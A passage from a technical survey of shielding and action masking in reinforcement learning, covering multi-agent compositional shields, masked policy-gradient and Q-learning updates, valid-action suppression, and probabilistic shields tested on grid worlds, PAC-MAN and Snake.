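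Factored shields can make robots wait unnecessarily at a border. Suppose one robot is about to leave a region, and a second robot right behind it is due to step into the cell it vacates. The shield for their region has no information about whether the neighbouring shield will admit the first robot, so it must hold the second one back. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the fixed borders. Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. Shields merge when robots come close to each other and split again when they move apart. Xiao and colleagues report higher rewards and fewer steps than earlier methods on six grid maps.

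If all the robots gather in one place, their shields merge into a central shield, which has the same size problem. Xiao and colleagues look only k steps ahead so that the computation is fast enough to run while the robots move. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling object that this gives no lasting guarantee of safety, just as a three-step check gives none on a longer strip of ice. They add that factored shields save much computation only when the agents rarely interact.

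### A shield for each agent

Brorholt and colleagues divide the shielding by agent instead of by region. Each agent gets its own small shield, which uses only what that agent can observe and needs no communication once it is running. Whether separate shields are enough depends on how much the agents have to coordinate.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. The agents could be two robots on either side of an empty cell, with 0 for waiting and 1 for entering. A central shield can allow all three safe pairs, but separate shields can't, because each has to check its own robot's action without access to the other's choice. If each shield allows every action that occurs in some safe pair, both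 robots may enter and collide. If each allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both must wait forever.

Adalat and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Melcer and colleagues that starts from one safe joint action and adds actions to each agent's list as long as every combination remains safe. In the example, it could keep (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the first robot may enter and the second must wait. It would then exclude (0, 1), even if that pair earned the most reward. The method also has to compute the central shield first, which becomes impossible with many agents.

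Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield by using assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a system correct one component at a time. Each component is guaranteed to follow its own rule as long as certain other components follow theirs.

Their main example is a line of cars. The environment controls the front car, and each car behind it chooses every second whether to brake, coast or accelerate. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A car in the middle can't guarantee this alone, because the car behind may run into it. After a crash both cars come to a standstill, so the damaged car can no longer avoid hitting the one in front. A shield for the middle car therefore exists only under the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, which the rear car's shield can guarantee.

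Brorholt and colleagues number the agents so that each relies only on agents with lower numbers. In the line of cars, the rearmost car is number 1 and relies on nobody. The shield for agent i then takes three steps:

1. Remove from the model all behaviour that the rules of agents 1 to i − 1 exclude.
2. Reduce the model to the variables that agent i can observe, and count an observation as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe.
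3. Solve an ordinary safety game on this smaller model.

The order prevents circular reasoning. Without it, the first agent might be guaranteed safe only if the second is, and the second only if the first is. Both guarantees would then hold even if the two agents failed together. With the order, the first guarantee depends on no other, and each later one depends only on earlier ones.

Computing separate shields is much faster than computing a central one. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars and the full 200 metres, the separate shields took 6.5 seconds, because all the cars observe the same kinds of variables and can use copies of one shield. The method does not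 require this shortcut. In a second example, a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, two types of shield were enough, and computing them took less than a second.

### The price of separate shields

The guarantees that make separate shields possible also restrict the agents. In the chemical plant, no tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply the consumers must never run dry. Shields for those two tanks can't guarantee this unless the tanks upstream also keep some liquid. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require that none of the ten tanks ever run dry, which forbids some behaviour that the original rule allows. They acknowledge that a central shield may allow more behaviour and so lead to better policies. Someone also has to find suitable guarantees by hand, which they call "an art".

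The restrictions can still help with learning, because they make the agents less dependent on one another. Once the shields rule out crashes from behind, a car's observations depend only on the cars in front of it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore trained the cars one at a time, starting with the first one behind the lead car. They scored the cars by summing all the gaps over 100 seconds, so a lower score means the cars follow more closely. Cars trained in this order scored 26,435, or roughly 29 metres per gap. Shielded cars that acted at random averaged 71,871, and a single learner that controlled all the cars under the same shields did only slightly better.

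For comparison, they trained unshielded cars with MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent learning method, and a penalty for unsafe states. Many of the policies had costs above 100,000, mainly because of the penalties. The best policy had a cost of 16,854, but its cars followed each other so closely that they risked crashing. The difference between that figure and 26,435 doesn't isolate the added cost of safety, since the learning methods differ too. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents trained one at a time had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO policy.

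Adalat and colleagues try to recover some of the lost freedom. They let agents rely on one another in a circle and avoid the logical trap by checking all the promises together. Their program removes states in passes, as for a single agent, but applies a stricter test. It keeps a state only if it can give each agent a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads to a remaining state. The initial state must remain, and the promises together must imply the overall rule.

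In the example with two robots, one set of promises requires the second robot to wait, so the first can enter. A different set allows the reverse. No single set allows all three safe pairs, so the program prepares a library of sets that have passed the check. During training, it tries them in turn and gradually favours those under which the team gets the most reward. It switches sets only between episodes, so every episode is safe whichever set it uses.

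One of their six test environments is a seven-by-four grid with two doors. Each door stays open only while a robot stands on its pressure plate, and a third robot, the runner, has to pass through both doors to reach the goal. The rule requires that the runner always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises from the other two robots, the runner's mask must allow for either of them stepping off its plate, so it keeps the runner away from the doors and the runner can't reach the goal. If both promise to stay on their plates, the mask lets the runner through.

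In this environment and two others, separate shields cannot enforce the chosen rule without promises. In the remaining three, agents with promises earned more reward than agents with separate shields without promises, and nearly as much as a shielded learner that controlled the whole team. Each result comes from only three training runs.

The circular check requires more computation because the program works on the combined states of the environment and all the agents' promises, whereas Brorholt and colleagues solve a small game for each agent. The default test environments have only two or three learning agents, so the tests show what promises can recover but not whether the method could handle a line of ten cars.

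## How masking changes policy-gradient learning (from 2020)

A learner with a table of estimates can obey a pre-shield by skipping the forbidden entries when it chooses an action. Policy-gradient algorithms instead use a neural network that gives every action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. Huang and Ontañón found no theoretical justification for masking actions in such networks, and published accounts usually described the practice in only a few sentences.

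### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(l(a)) / (sum of exp(l(b)) over all actions b)

To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a large negative number before applying the softmax. Huang and Ontañón suggest −100,000,000. Its exponential is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so the masked action has probability zero and the probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 1. A less extreme number would weaken a safety guarantee. With a logit of −20 for the forbidden action and 1 for each of three others, the agent would still choose the forbidden action about once in four billion steps.

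The simplest policy-gradient algorithm lets the agent act, then updates the network to raise the chosen action's log-probability in proportion to the return that followed. For a softmax policy, the gradient of this log-probability is 1 − π(a) with respect to the logit of the chosen action a, and −π(b) with respect to the logit of any other action b. When the return is positive, the update therefore pushes the chosen action's logit up and every other logit down in proportion to that action's probability.

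Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with a single decision between four actions, a0 to a3. All four logits are 1, and the return is always 1. Suppose that a2 is invalid and the agent samples a0:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
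| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask affects learning as well as the choice of action, because the logit of a2 no longer changes. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, derive the same result for any number of actions. They point out that, oddly, training never penalizes an invalid action, although it lowers the probability of a valid action that turns out badly.

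### Why this is a true gradient

Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed through the mask, shown in the masked row of the table, is the true gradient of the masked policy's expected return, even though the mask comes from outside the network, from the rules of a game or from a shield. These algorithms rely on the policy gradient theorem, which requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged, which has derivative 1, or replaces it with a constant, which has derivative 0. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax that follows, so the masked policy meets the requirement.

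The proof works because the mask depends only on the state. This is also true of a shield if the state includes the shield's memory, such as the corridor's counter. The proof would not cover a mask that depended on the network's current probabilities, because a tiny change in the parameters could then add or remove an action.

### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

A programmer can easily apply the mask when sampling actions, so the agent never takes an invalid one, but then compute the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón call this naive invalid action masking.

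They do not calculate its average effect, but it follows from their example. The agent chooses a0, a1 and a3 a third of the time each, so the expected update is the average of three unmasked gradients:

⅓ ([0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] + [−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25] + [−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75]) = [0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083]

All three valid actions earn 1, so no change can improve the masked policy, and the correct expected update is zero. But the naive version keeps changing the network, mostly by lowering the probability of an action the agent can't take.

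The same calculation works for any returns. In a given state, the naive update differs from the correct one on average by

G × (masked probabilities − unmasked probabilities)

where G is the average return of the masked policy from that state. If G is positive, the extra term pushes invalid actions down, and the push fades as their unmasked probabilities approach zero. If G is negative, the direction reverses. With a return of −1 for every valid action, the expected update in the example is [−0.083, −0.083, 0.25, −0.083], so training makes the invalid action more likely. Many grid worlds charge the agent for every step, which makes negative returns common. The agent remains safe as long as the mask is there, but the network underneath increasingly favours the forbidden action.

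If G is zero, the two updates agree on average. Many algorithms come close to this because they use the advantage, which is the return minus an estimate of the average return from that state. This fits a result that *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) attributes to Hou and colleagues (2023), that the naive policy gradient remains valid.

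Huang and Ontañón trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses advantages, so the example probably exaggerates the drift in their experiments. They still found that naive masking changed the policy far more per update than any other method they tried. They measured this change using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart.

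Errors in the estimated averages would leave some of the drift. A second cause may be how far the unmasked policy has to move. On the largest map tested, the agent usually has two valid units to choose from among 576 cells. With the mask, each unit starts with a probability of about one half, so its log probability can rise by at most 0.69. Without the mask, the same unit starts at about 1 in 576, so its log probability can rise by 6.4. PPO removes the incentive to change a sampled action's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates, but this does not strictly limit the change in the whole distribution.

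The same mismatch has since appeared in the training of language models, where the actions are tokens, or pieces of text. Programs often sample only from the most probable tokens. *Stale but Stable* (2026) warns that if the update then uses the full vocabulary, it assigns probability to tokens that could never have been sampled. One remedy is to record which tokens were available and apply the same mask in the update. The paper's experiments used the simpler method of sampling from the full vocabulary, and the KL divergence between the sampling and training policies was around 0.001. A shielded agent can't switch its mask off, so its program should store the mask at every step and reuse it in the update.

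### Four ways to handle invalid actions

Huang and Ontañón compared four methods in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game, on square maps 4, 10, 16 and 24 cells wide. The agent had to harvest resources, earning 1 point for picking up a load and 1 for bringing it to the base, so a return of 40 means 20 loads. A game lasted at most 200 steps. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four runs.

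An order in µRTS has eight parts, including the unit that receives it, the type of action and a direction. On the largest map, there are more than three billion combinations. The network chose each part independently, which reduced the number of logits to 1,188. The mask covered only the unit and the attack target. Masking all eight parts independently would not have excluded every impossible order, because whether a unit can harvest to the north depends on which unit it is. Separate shields for two robots have the same problem when only one pair of moves is unsafe.

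The first method was a penalty for every invalid action, of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point. The others were proper masking, naive masking, and proper masking during training with the mask removed for the test. The table gives the average return over the last ten games, with the best of the four penalties for each map:

| Map | Best penalty | Masking | Naive masking | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
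| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Proper masking reached 40 on every map. It took 9% of the training steps on the smallest map and 18% on the largest, which has 36 times as many cells. Huang and Ontañón describe the share as consistently about 12%, which is too low for the largest map, but the increase is still small compared with the growth in map size.

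Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the size of the penalty mattered. A penalty of 0.01 led to a return of 40 and a penalty of 1 to a return of 0. On the larger maps, the agents failed with or without a penalty. Those without one were still selecting an invalid unit on more than 185 of the 200 steps at the end of training. Most of those with one rarely did so by then, but they earned no more than 1 point. An agent could get this result by selecting the base every time, which is a reliable choice because the base never moves.

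Huang and Ontañón emphasise that penalised agents struggle to find even the first reward. On the ten-by-ten map, agents with a penalty of 1 took about 17,000 steps to find it, or 3.43% of training, while masked agents took about 250. (The paper's text assigns the 3.43% to a penalty of 0.01, but its table gives 1.57% for that setting.) A late first reward can't fully explain why penalised agents learn poorly, though, because on the 16-by-16 map they found a reward after about 2,200 steps and still learned almost nothing from it.

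Naive masking earned good returns. On the smallest map it beat proper masking, because the agent learned to cross the map and harvest more resources there. But it was slow to learn on the largest map, where it needed 49% of the training steps to reach a stable solution. Huang and Ontañón warn that the large policy changes might hurt performance on harder tasks, which seems plausible, but they tested only harvesting.

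### Taking the mask away

Agents trained with a mask kept between 43% and 84% of their return when the mask was removed. On the two largest maps, they then selected an invalid unit on at least 150 of the 200 steps.

The four-action example suggests why. After one masked update with a step size of 1, the logits are 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. The logit of the invalid action a2 is unchanged, while those of the valid actions a1 and a3 have fallen. Without the mask, a2 would now have a probability of 0.23, compared with 0.16 each for a1 and a3. A real network shares parameters between actions, so its masked logits do move, but nothing in the training moves them in the right direction. On a large map, hundreds of invalid actions compete with two valid ones.

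A single wrong choice can make a violation unavoidable, so a network trained with a shield shouldn't run without it, however well it performed in training.

Lassoued and colleagues propose a way to make the network itself avoid invalid actions. They add a term to the training objective that penalises the total probability the policy gives to them:

L = λ × (sum of π(a) over the invalid actions a)

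λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this one acts directly on the probabilities of invalid actions, so the agent doesn't have to try an invalid action first. Its effect weakens as those probabilities approach zero, which they never reach. The added term may make a missing mask less harmful, but it can't provide a shield's guarantee.

Their ablation study removes the ordinary mask to measure what it contributes, but doesn't test the added term. The task was to schedule 15 jobs on 15 machines that broke down at random. Whenever the unmasked agent chose an invalid action, the environment carried out a random valid one instead, which amounts to a post-shield with random replacements. Over five million steps, the masked agent's reward rose steadily, while the unmasked agent's fluctuated and ended lower. The result supports the advice to mask invalid actions before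 the agent chooses, where the algorithm allows it. However, random replacement is a crude post-shield, and a ranking of actions, like the one Alshiekh and colleagues use, might have narrowed the gap.

### Masking in Q-learning

Q-learning has no softmax, but a programmer can make a similar mistake by masking only the choice of action. The algorithm also uses its value estimates in the update, where it computes the best value at the next state. Without a mask there, that calculation includes actions the agent will not be allowed to take.

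*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows with a small example that masking a policy only after training can lead to the wrong policy. The agent first chooses whether to go up or down. Going up leads to a second choice, between an unsafe path with a return of 3 and a safe path with a return of 1. Going down leads to a safe path with a return of 2. Ordinary Q-learning values going up at 3, so the agent learns to go up. If a mask then blocks the unsafe path, the agent still goes up and gets 1, although it could have safely got 2 by going down.

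The remedy is to restrict the maximum in the update as well:

target = r + γ × max of Q(s′, a) over the actions a allowed in s′

With this target, the upper branch is worth only 1, and the agent takes the lower branch for a return of 2. The same formula works for deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network. The program must then save or recompute the mask of allowed actions for the next state of every stored step.

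Both agents in the example obey the rule, and the restricted maximum affects only how much reward they collect. Omitting it is therefore an easy mistake to overlook, since safety tests won't detect it. More training doesn't help either, because the estimates are accurate for a different problem, one in which the unsafe path is open. The restricted maximum also excludes the untested initial estimates that can mislead a learner whose shield is active from the start.

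Restricting the update can also speed up learning. Kalweit and colleagues extended the example with up to ten tempting branches that led through unsafe states. They compared the restricted update with Q-learning that received an infinitely negative reward for entering such a state. The restricted update needed 25% fewer samples with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten, because the agent didn't have to discover each unsafe branch separately.

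Rastgoftar applies the restricted update to a simulated hypersonic aircraft. The controller chooses among 20 combinations of throttle and angle of attack, and a program first removes dead-end states in passes, much as in the safety game for the corridor. To avoid abrupt changes, the controller normally considers only allowed actions close to the previous one, but the update takes the maximum over all allowed actions. Rastgoftar presents this as a way to keep the values faithful to the real choices, but by the reasoning used for the fork, it seems to make them less faithful, because the update can again use the values of actions that the controller will not consider at the next step. In the published flight, the aircraft recovers without violating the hard limits, but there is no comparison with other updates to show whether this one does any harm.

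### Why training without a mask fails

Masked agents learn much better than unmasked ones, partly because unmasked agents waste turns on invalid actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause. Without masking, training lowers an action's probability in states where it is invalid, and because the network shares parameters between states, the probability also falls in unvisited states where the action is valid. The proof that masking yields a true gradient doesn't explain the difference in learning, because the ordinary gradient is also a true gradient for the unmasked policy.

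In one example, an agent is in a corridor with a staircase at the far end. It has to walk right to the staircase and then choose "descend", which is valid nowhere else. Each update along the way makes "right" more likely and the other actions, including "descend", less likely. By the time the agent reaches the staircase, it is unlikely to choose "descend".

Suppose the agent has four actions, each with a probability of 0.25, and that in the corridor "right" earns 1 and the others earn 0. The average return is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for "right" and −0.25 for each of the others. The expected change in a logit is the action's probability times its advantage, so the logit for "right" rises by about 0.19 and each of the others falls by about 0.06. If the network represents the staircase exactly like the corridor, the logit for "descend" also falls by about 0.06 there. If the two representations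 overlap by 0.8, it falls by 0.05.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove a general bound for policies whose logits are linear in a set of features:

z(s, a) = φ(s) · w(a)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes the state, and w(a) is a list of weights for the action. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the last layer before the logits. Let a be the action and s* a state where it is valid but which the agent has not visited. The theorem has two conditions:

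1. In every visited state, a is invalid and earns less than the best valid action by some positive margin.
2. The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states. Formally, φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0, where E is the average over visited states and c(s) is the probability of a in s times the size of its negative advantage.

The first condition is natural for invalid actions, which achieve nothing. Zabounidis and colleagues also count unsafe actions as invalid, and for those the condition can fail. In the corridor with the coin, it fails when the penalty for falling into the pit is 1, but holds when the penalty is 10, once the agent's estimates reflect it. Training then lowers the probability of "east", possibly also in cells where east is the right way. This may be one reason high penalties discourage exploration.

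Under both conditions, each training step τ lowers the logit of a at s* by

κ(τ) = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)]

where η is the learning rate. Let K be the sum of these reductions over the first T steps. If all n actions started with equal probability at s*, then

π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

The first condition implies that the average update subtracts a positive multiple of the visited features from the weights w(a). The second implies that this subtraction lowers the logit of a at s*, by K in total. The changes in all n logits sum to zero because the advantages average zero under the policy. Since the exponential function is convex, the softmax denominator therefore never falls below its starting value, so the probability of a at s* is at most exp(−K)/n.

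The theorem doesn't establish Zabounidis and colleagues' conclusion that suppression grows exponentially with the number of training steps. The bound is exponential in K, but K grows ever more slowly because each reduction is proportional to the remaining probability of action a in the visited states. If the corridor and the staircase had identical features, the bound would fall no faster than roughly 1/T. A decline at that rate would still make a rare action very unlikely over a long training run.

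A common remedy for vanishing probabilities is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a lower limit for the probability when the bonus has weight β and r is the largest possible reward:

exp(−r / (β(1 − γ)))

The limit offers little protection in practice. With r = 1 and the settings Huang and Ontañón used in µRTS, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it equals exp(−10,000). The derivation is also doubtful because it assumes that the bonus acts at s*, where the agent has not been and so gets no updates. A larger β would raise the limit, but it would also make the agent choose poor actions more often in other states.

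Masking removes the direct cause, because the logit of "descend" doesn't affect the masked policy and receives no gradient while the action is invalid. The probability of "descend" at the staircase can still fall somewhat if "right" is also valid there, because the logit of "right" has grown in the meantime.

### Suppression in larger games

Measurements by Zabounidis and colleagues support this mechanism. They trained agents in Craftax, a grid survival game with 43 actions, of which five to eight are typically valid at any time. Descending requires a ladder and killing eight monsters on the current floor. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. In a corridor from the game MiniHack, the probability of opening a door also fell, from 0.09 to below 0.001. With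 masks, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

The effect on the final return was much smaller. After a billion frames of Craftax, three types of network scored 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 without a mask and 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the differences were below 1 point, and one network did slightly better without the mask. Unmasked agents eventually visit enough ladders to relearn the action, so suppression seems to delay learning more than prevent it.

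The gap was much wider in µRTS, at 40 points versus 1 or less. The agents there had only 500,000 steps to recover, and usually only two of the hundreds of cells held valid units. Suppression may also have contributed directly. Selecting a cell is invalid until a worker moves there, so a penalty for selecting empty cells could have made the agent less likely to select a worker that later moved into one. This can't explain the low scores of the agents without a penalty, which kept selecting invalid units until the end.

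Masked agents that lost their masks did worse in the more recent experiments than in earlier ones. In Craftax, the return fell to about −0.9 for all three networks, the score of an agent that achieves nothing and loses nine health points. Zabounidis and colleagues list these results under predicted masks, but the agents had never trained a predictor, so a useless mask may have lowered the return further than having no mask would have.

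They trace the failure to the network's learned features. Activations in the last hidden layer were almost the same in states where an action was valid and states where it was not, with a correlation of 0.8 to 1. The mask had always excluded invalid actions during training, so the network did not need to represent the difference. When they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and the largest network scored 43.2 in Craftax using its own predictions instead of the true mask.

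## Shields for worlds with chance (from 2020)

A shield computed from a safety game does not account for how likely each outcome is. Suppose a gust at B carries the agent to C with probability 0.01, whichever action the agent chooses. The shield then keeps the agent at A forever, and would do the same if the probability were one in a billion.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how restrictive such a shield can be on a five-by-three grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, an agent that pursued only the reward had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. The shield reduced this risk to zero but accepted only 2% of the agent's choices.

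### The risk of an action

A more tolerant shield needs to know how dangerous each action is. The usual measure is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes the action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = sum of P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) over all next states s′

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. The value v(s′) is the lowest risk of any action at s′, or 1 if the rule is already broken there.

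Programs called probabilistic model checkers can calculate v in passes, much as a program computes the winning region of a safety game. They start with v at 1 in the states that break the rule and 0 everywhere else, then recalculate v for every state using the values from the previous pass. In the windy corridor, v rises to 1 at D in the first pass, to 1 at C in the second and to 0.01 at B in the third. After h passes, v is the lowest possible probability of a violation within h steps.

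The values approach the true risk from below, so a program that stops too early underestimates it. Sound algorithms also compute an upper bound and continue until the two are close.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

A shield can compare each risk with a fixed limit or with the risk of the safest action available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, chose the relative comparison. Their shield allows an action if

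δ × risk(s, a) ≤ v(s)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 1 only the safest actions remain. An absolute threshold λ allows every action with a risk of at most λ. The table applies both rules to the windy corridor:

| State | Risk of west, stay, east | Allowed with λ = 0.01 | Allowed with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.01 | west, stay, east | west, stay |
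| B, first step | 0.01, 0.0199, 1 | west | west, stay |
| B, second step | 0.01, 1, 1 | west | west |

At A, the safest actions carry no risk, so twice the minimum risk is also zero, and the relative shield forbids going east. Wherever the minimum risk is zero, the relative shield allows only actions without risk for any positive δ, just like the ordinary shield. In all four models that Heck and colleagues tested, the agent could avoid all risk from the start, and the relative shield gave the same results as the ordinary one.

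At B, the relative shield is the more lenient of the two. Because a risk of 0.01 is unavoidable there, it lets the agent stay for a second step, which nearly doubles the risk. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) see this flexibility as an advantage, since in some situations every action is dangerous. A relative threshold also always leaves the agent at least one action, because the safest action passes the test.

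An absolute threshold may leave the agent with no permitted actions. If the gust has carried the agent to C, every action there has a risk of 1. The shield then needs a fallback, which is usually to allow only the actions with the lowest risk. At C, this allows all three, since their risks are equal. The agent can reach such a state without any error in the model or the shield if it takes a small permitted risk and is unlucky.

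### PAC-MAN with a shield

Jansen and colleagues tested their method on a task with service robots and on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while fleeing ghosts. They report that shielded agents needed "orders of magnitude fewer episodes" to learn.

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), an earlier version of the work, the Q-learning agent in PAC-MAN received only three simple features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. An agent with these features can't distinguish an open corridor from a dead end with a ghost a few steps behind, however long it trains. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the shield's longer lookahead, which supplied information missing from the agent's features.

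The shield calculated risk over only a limited number of steps. In a game with persistent pursuers, the probability of eventually getting caught is often 1 whatever the player does. All actions then have the same risk, so neither kind of threshold can separate good moves from bad ones. Small errors in the model also add up over a long horizon. A short horizon avoids both problems, but the shield may then allow the agent into a trap that closes only after the horizon ends.

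Könighofer and colleagues report that an earlier shield by Jansen and colleagues, with a horizon of ten steps and four adversaries, took about six hours to compute in advance on a standard laptop. Even that was possible only because the program calculated the risk from each adversary separately and combined the results during play. This shortcut can underestimate the danger. If ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor, the player could escape either one alone but not both.

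### Computing the shield during play

Most of the situations in such a table never occur in a given game. The Snake study by Könighofer and colleagues therefore computes the shield while the agent is playing. In their two-player version of Snake, each snake moves through a maze and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the other does, or to cut the other snake off. A snake can choose its direction only at crossings, so the program can use the time it spends in a corridor:

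1. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the program works out where the opponent could be by the time the agent reaches the next crossing, and how probable each position is.
2. It extends this model by h steps beyond the crossing.
3. For each corridor that leaves the crossing, it calculates the lowest possible probability of a collision.
4. If the opponent makes a turn in the meantime, the program drops the possibilities that this rules out and updates the risks.
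5. When the agent arrives, the shield removes the corridors that are too risky.

The calculation requires a model of how likely the opponent is to choose each corridor. A designer could write this model from knowledge of the game or learn it from observed play. If the opponent plays differently from the model, the calculated risks are wrong.

For horizons of up to 17 steps, every measured calculation took at most a second. With a horizon of 20, calculations took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. For horizons close to 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds. Longer snakes hardly affected the time, although they greatly increase the number of possible positions in the whole game. The method does not guarantee that the calculation will finish in time, so the agent must be able to wait. It is also unsuitable for a grid world in which the agent chooses a new direction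 in every cell.

A Q-learning agent trained with the online shield won 96 of 100 games, while one trained without it won 54. The comparison heavily favours the shield because the agent's only feature was the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to avoid the opponent.

Könighofer and colleagues then trained deep Q-networks that received the positions of both snakes. In one experiment, the rewards encouraged the agent to take risks and cut the opponent off. Two of the four training methods gave the agent a penalty of 100 points for every blocked action, an idea similar to the punishment that Alshiekh and colleagues recorded for rejected actions. Each trained agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with an absolute threshold of 0.01:

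| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01, penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, λ = 0.5, penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the agents played without a shield, the one that had trained without one did best. The others had experienced few collisions or none and had not learned to avoid them. The penalties helped, but not enough to match the agent trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that an agent learns less from a penalty several moves before a possible crash than from the crash itself.

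With a shield, the training method made little difference. The gap between 906 and 925 wins could easily be due to chance, and the shielded agents never lost through a collision. However, all the agents trained with a shield had earned more reward during training. In a separate experiment with a more cautious agent, the strict threshold of 0.01 led to slightly lower training rewards than the threshold of 0.5 with penalties, because the shield kept the snake away from apples that were even slightly risky to reach.

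### Shields for MiniGrid

Few researchers outside formal verification have used probabilistic shields, partly because they had to write the model in a special language and connect the software themselves. Pranger and Könighofer try to remove both obstacles. Their Python library TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. MiniGridSafe, their extension of the popular grid-world library MiniGrid, adds slippery tiles and moving opponents and generates the model automatically. For other environments, the user still has to write the model.

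The software was tested on a slippery grid beside lava. On the slippery tiles, the agent slips with probability 0.1, either north or south depending on the tile's tilt. The shielded agents were trained using PPO with an action mask, with absolute thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and results were averaged over five runs for each setting. The agent without a shield kept falling into the lava throughout training, while both shielded agents earned high rewards early and entered the lava only a few times.

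The thresholds work roughly like a minimum distance from the lava. If each slip moves the agent one tile towards the lava, an agent beside the lava falls in on its next step with probability 0.1. An agent one tile further away falls in if it slips twice in a row, which has a probability of about 0.01. Two tiles further away, it would have to slip three times in a row, and the probability drops to about 0.001. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten therefore keeps the agent about one tile further away.

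In a second grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 when caught and lost 0.01 per step. Pranger and Könighofer used a threshold of 0 and calculated the risk for an opponent that always makes the most harmful move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent. Without a shield, the agent kept getting caught and its reward stayed low.

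Because MiniGridSafe generates each model from the environment, these experiments test shields only with error-free models. TempestPy also stores every state separately, which limits it to small state spaces.

### From one decision to a whole run

Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold regardless of environment behaviour". For thresholds above zero, the shield enforces the threshold only for single decisions, and only in states where some action meets it. It doesn't limit the probability of a violation during the run.

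The windy corridor illustrates the difference. With an absolute threshold of 0.01, the agent may go from A to B, because the risk of doing so is exactly 0.01. If it returns safely, it may go again. The definition of risk assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after each decision, which here means staying at A for ever, but the shield doesn't make it do so. After 100 visits to B, the probability that the gust has carried the agent away at least once is

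1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

After 300 visits it is 95%.

A threshold of 0 doesn't have this problem. An action with no risk leads only to states that also offer an action with no risk, so the guarantee covers the whole run. Pranger and Könighofer's statement is therefore correct for their experiment with the patrolling opponent, provided the agent starts in a state where it can avoid the opponent, but it is not correct for their lava experiment.

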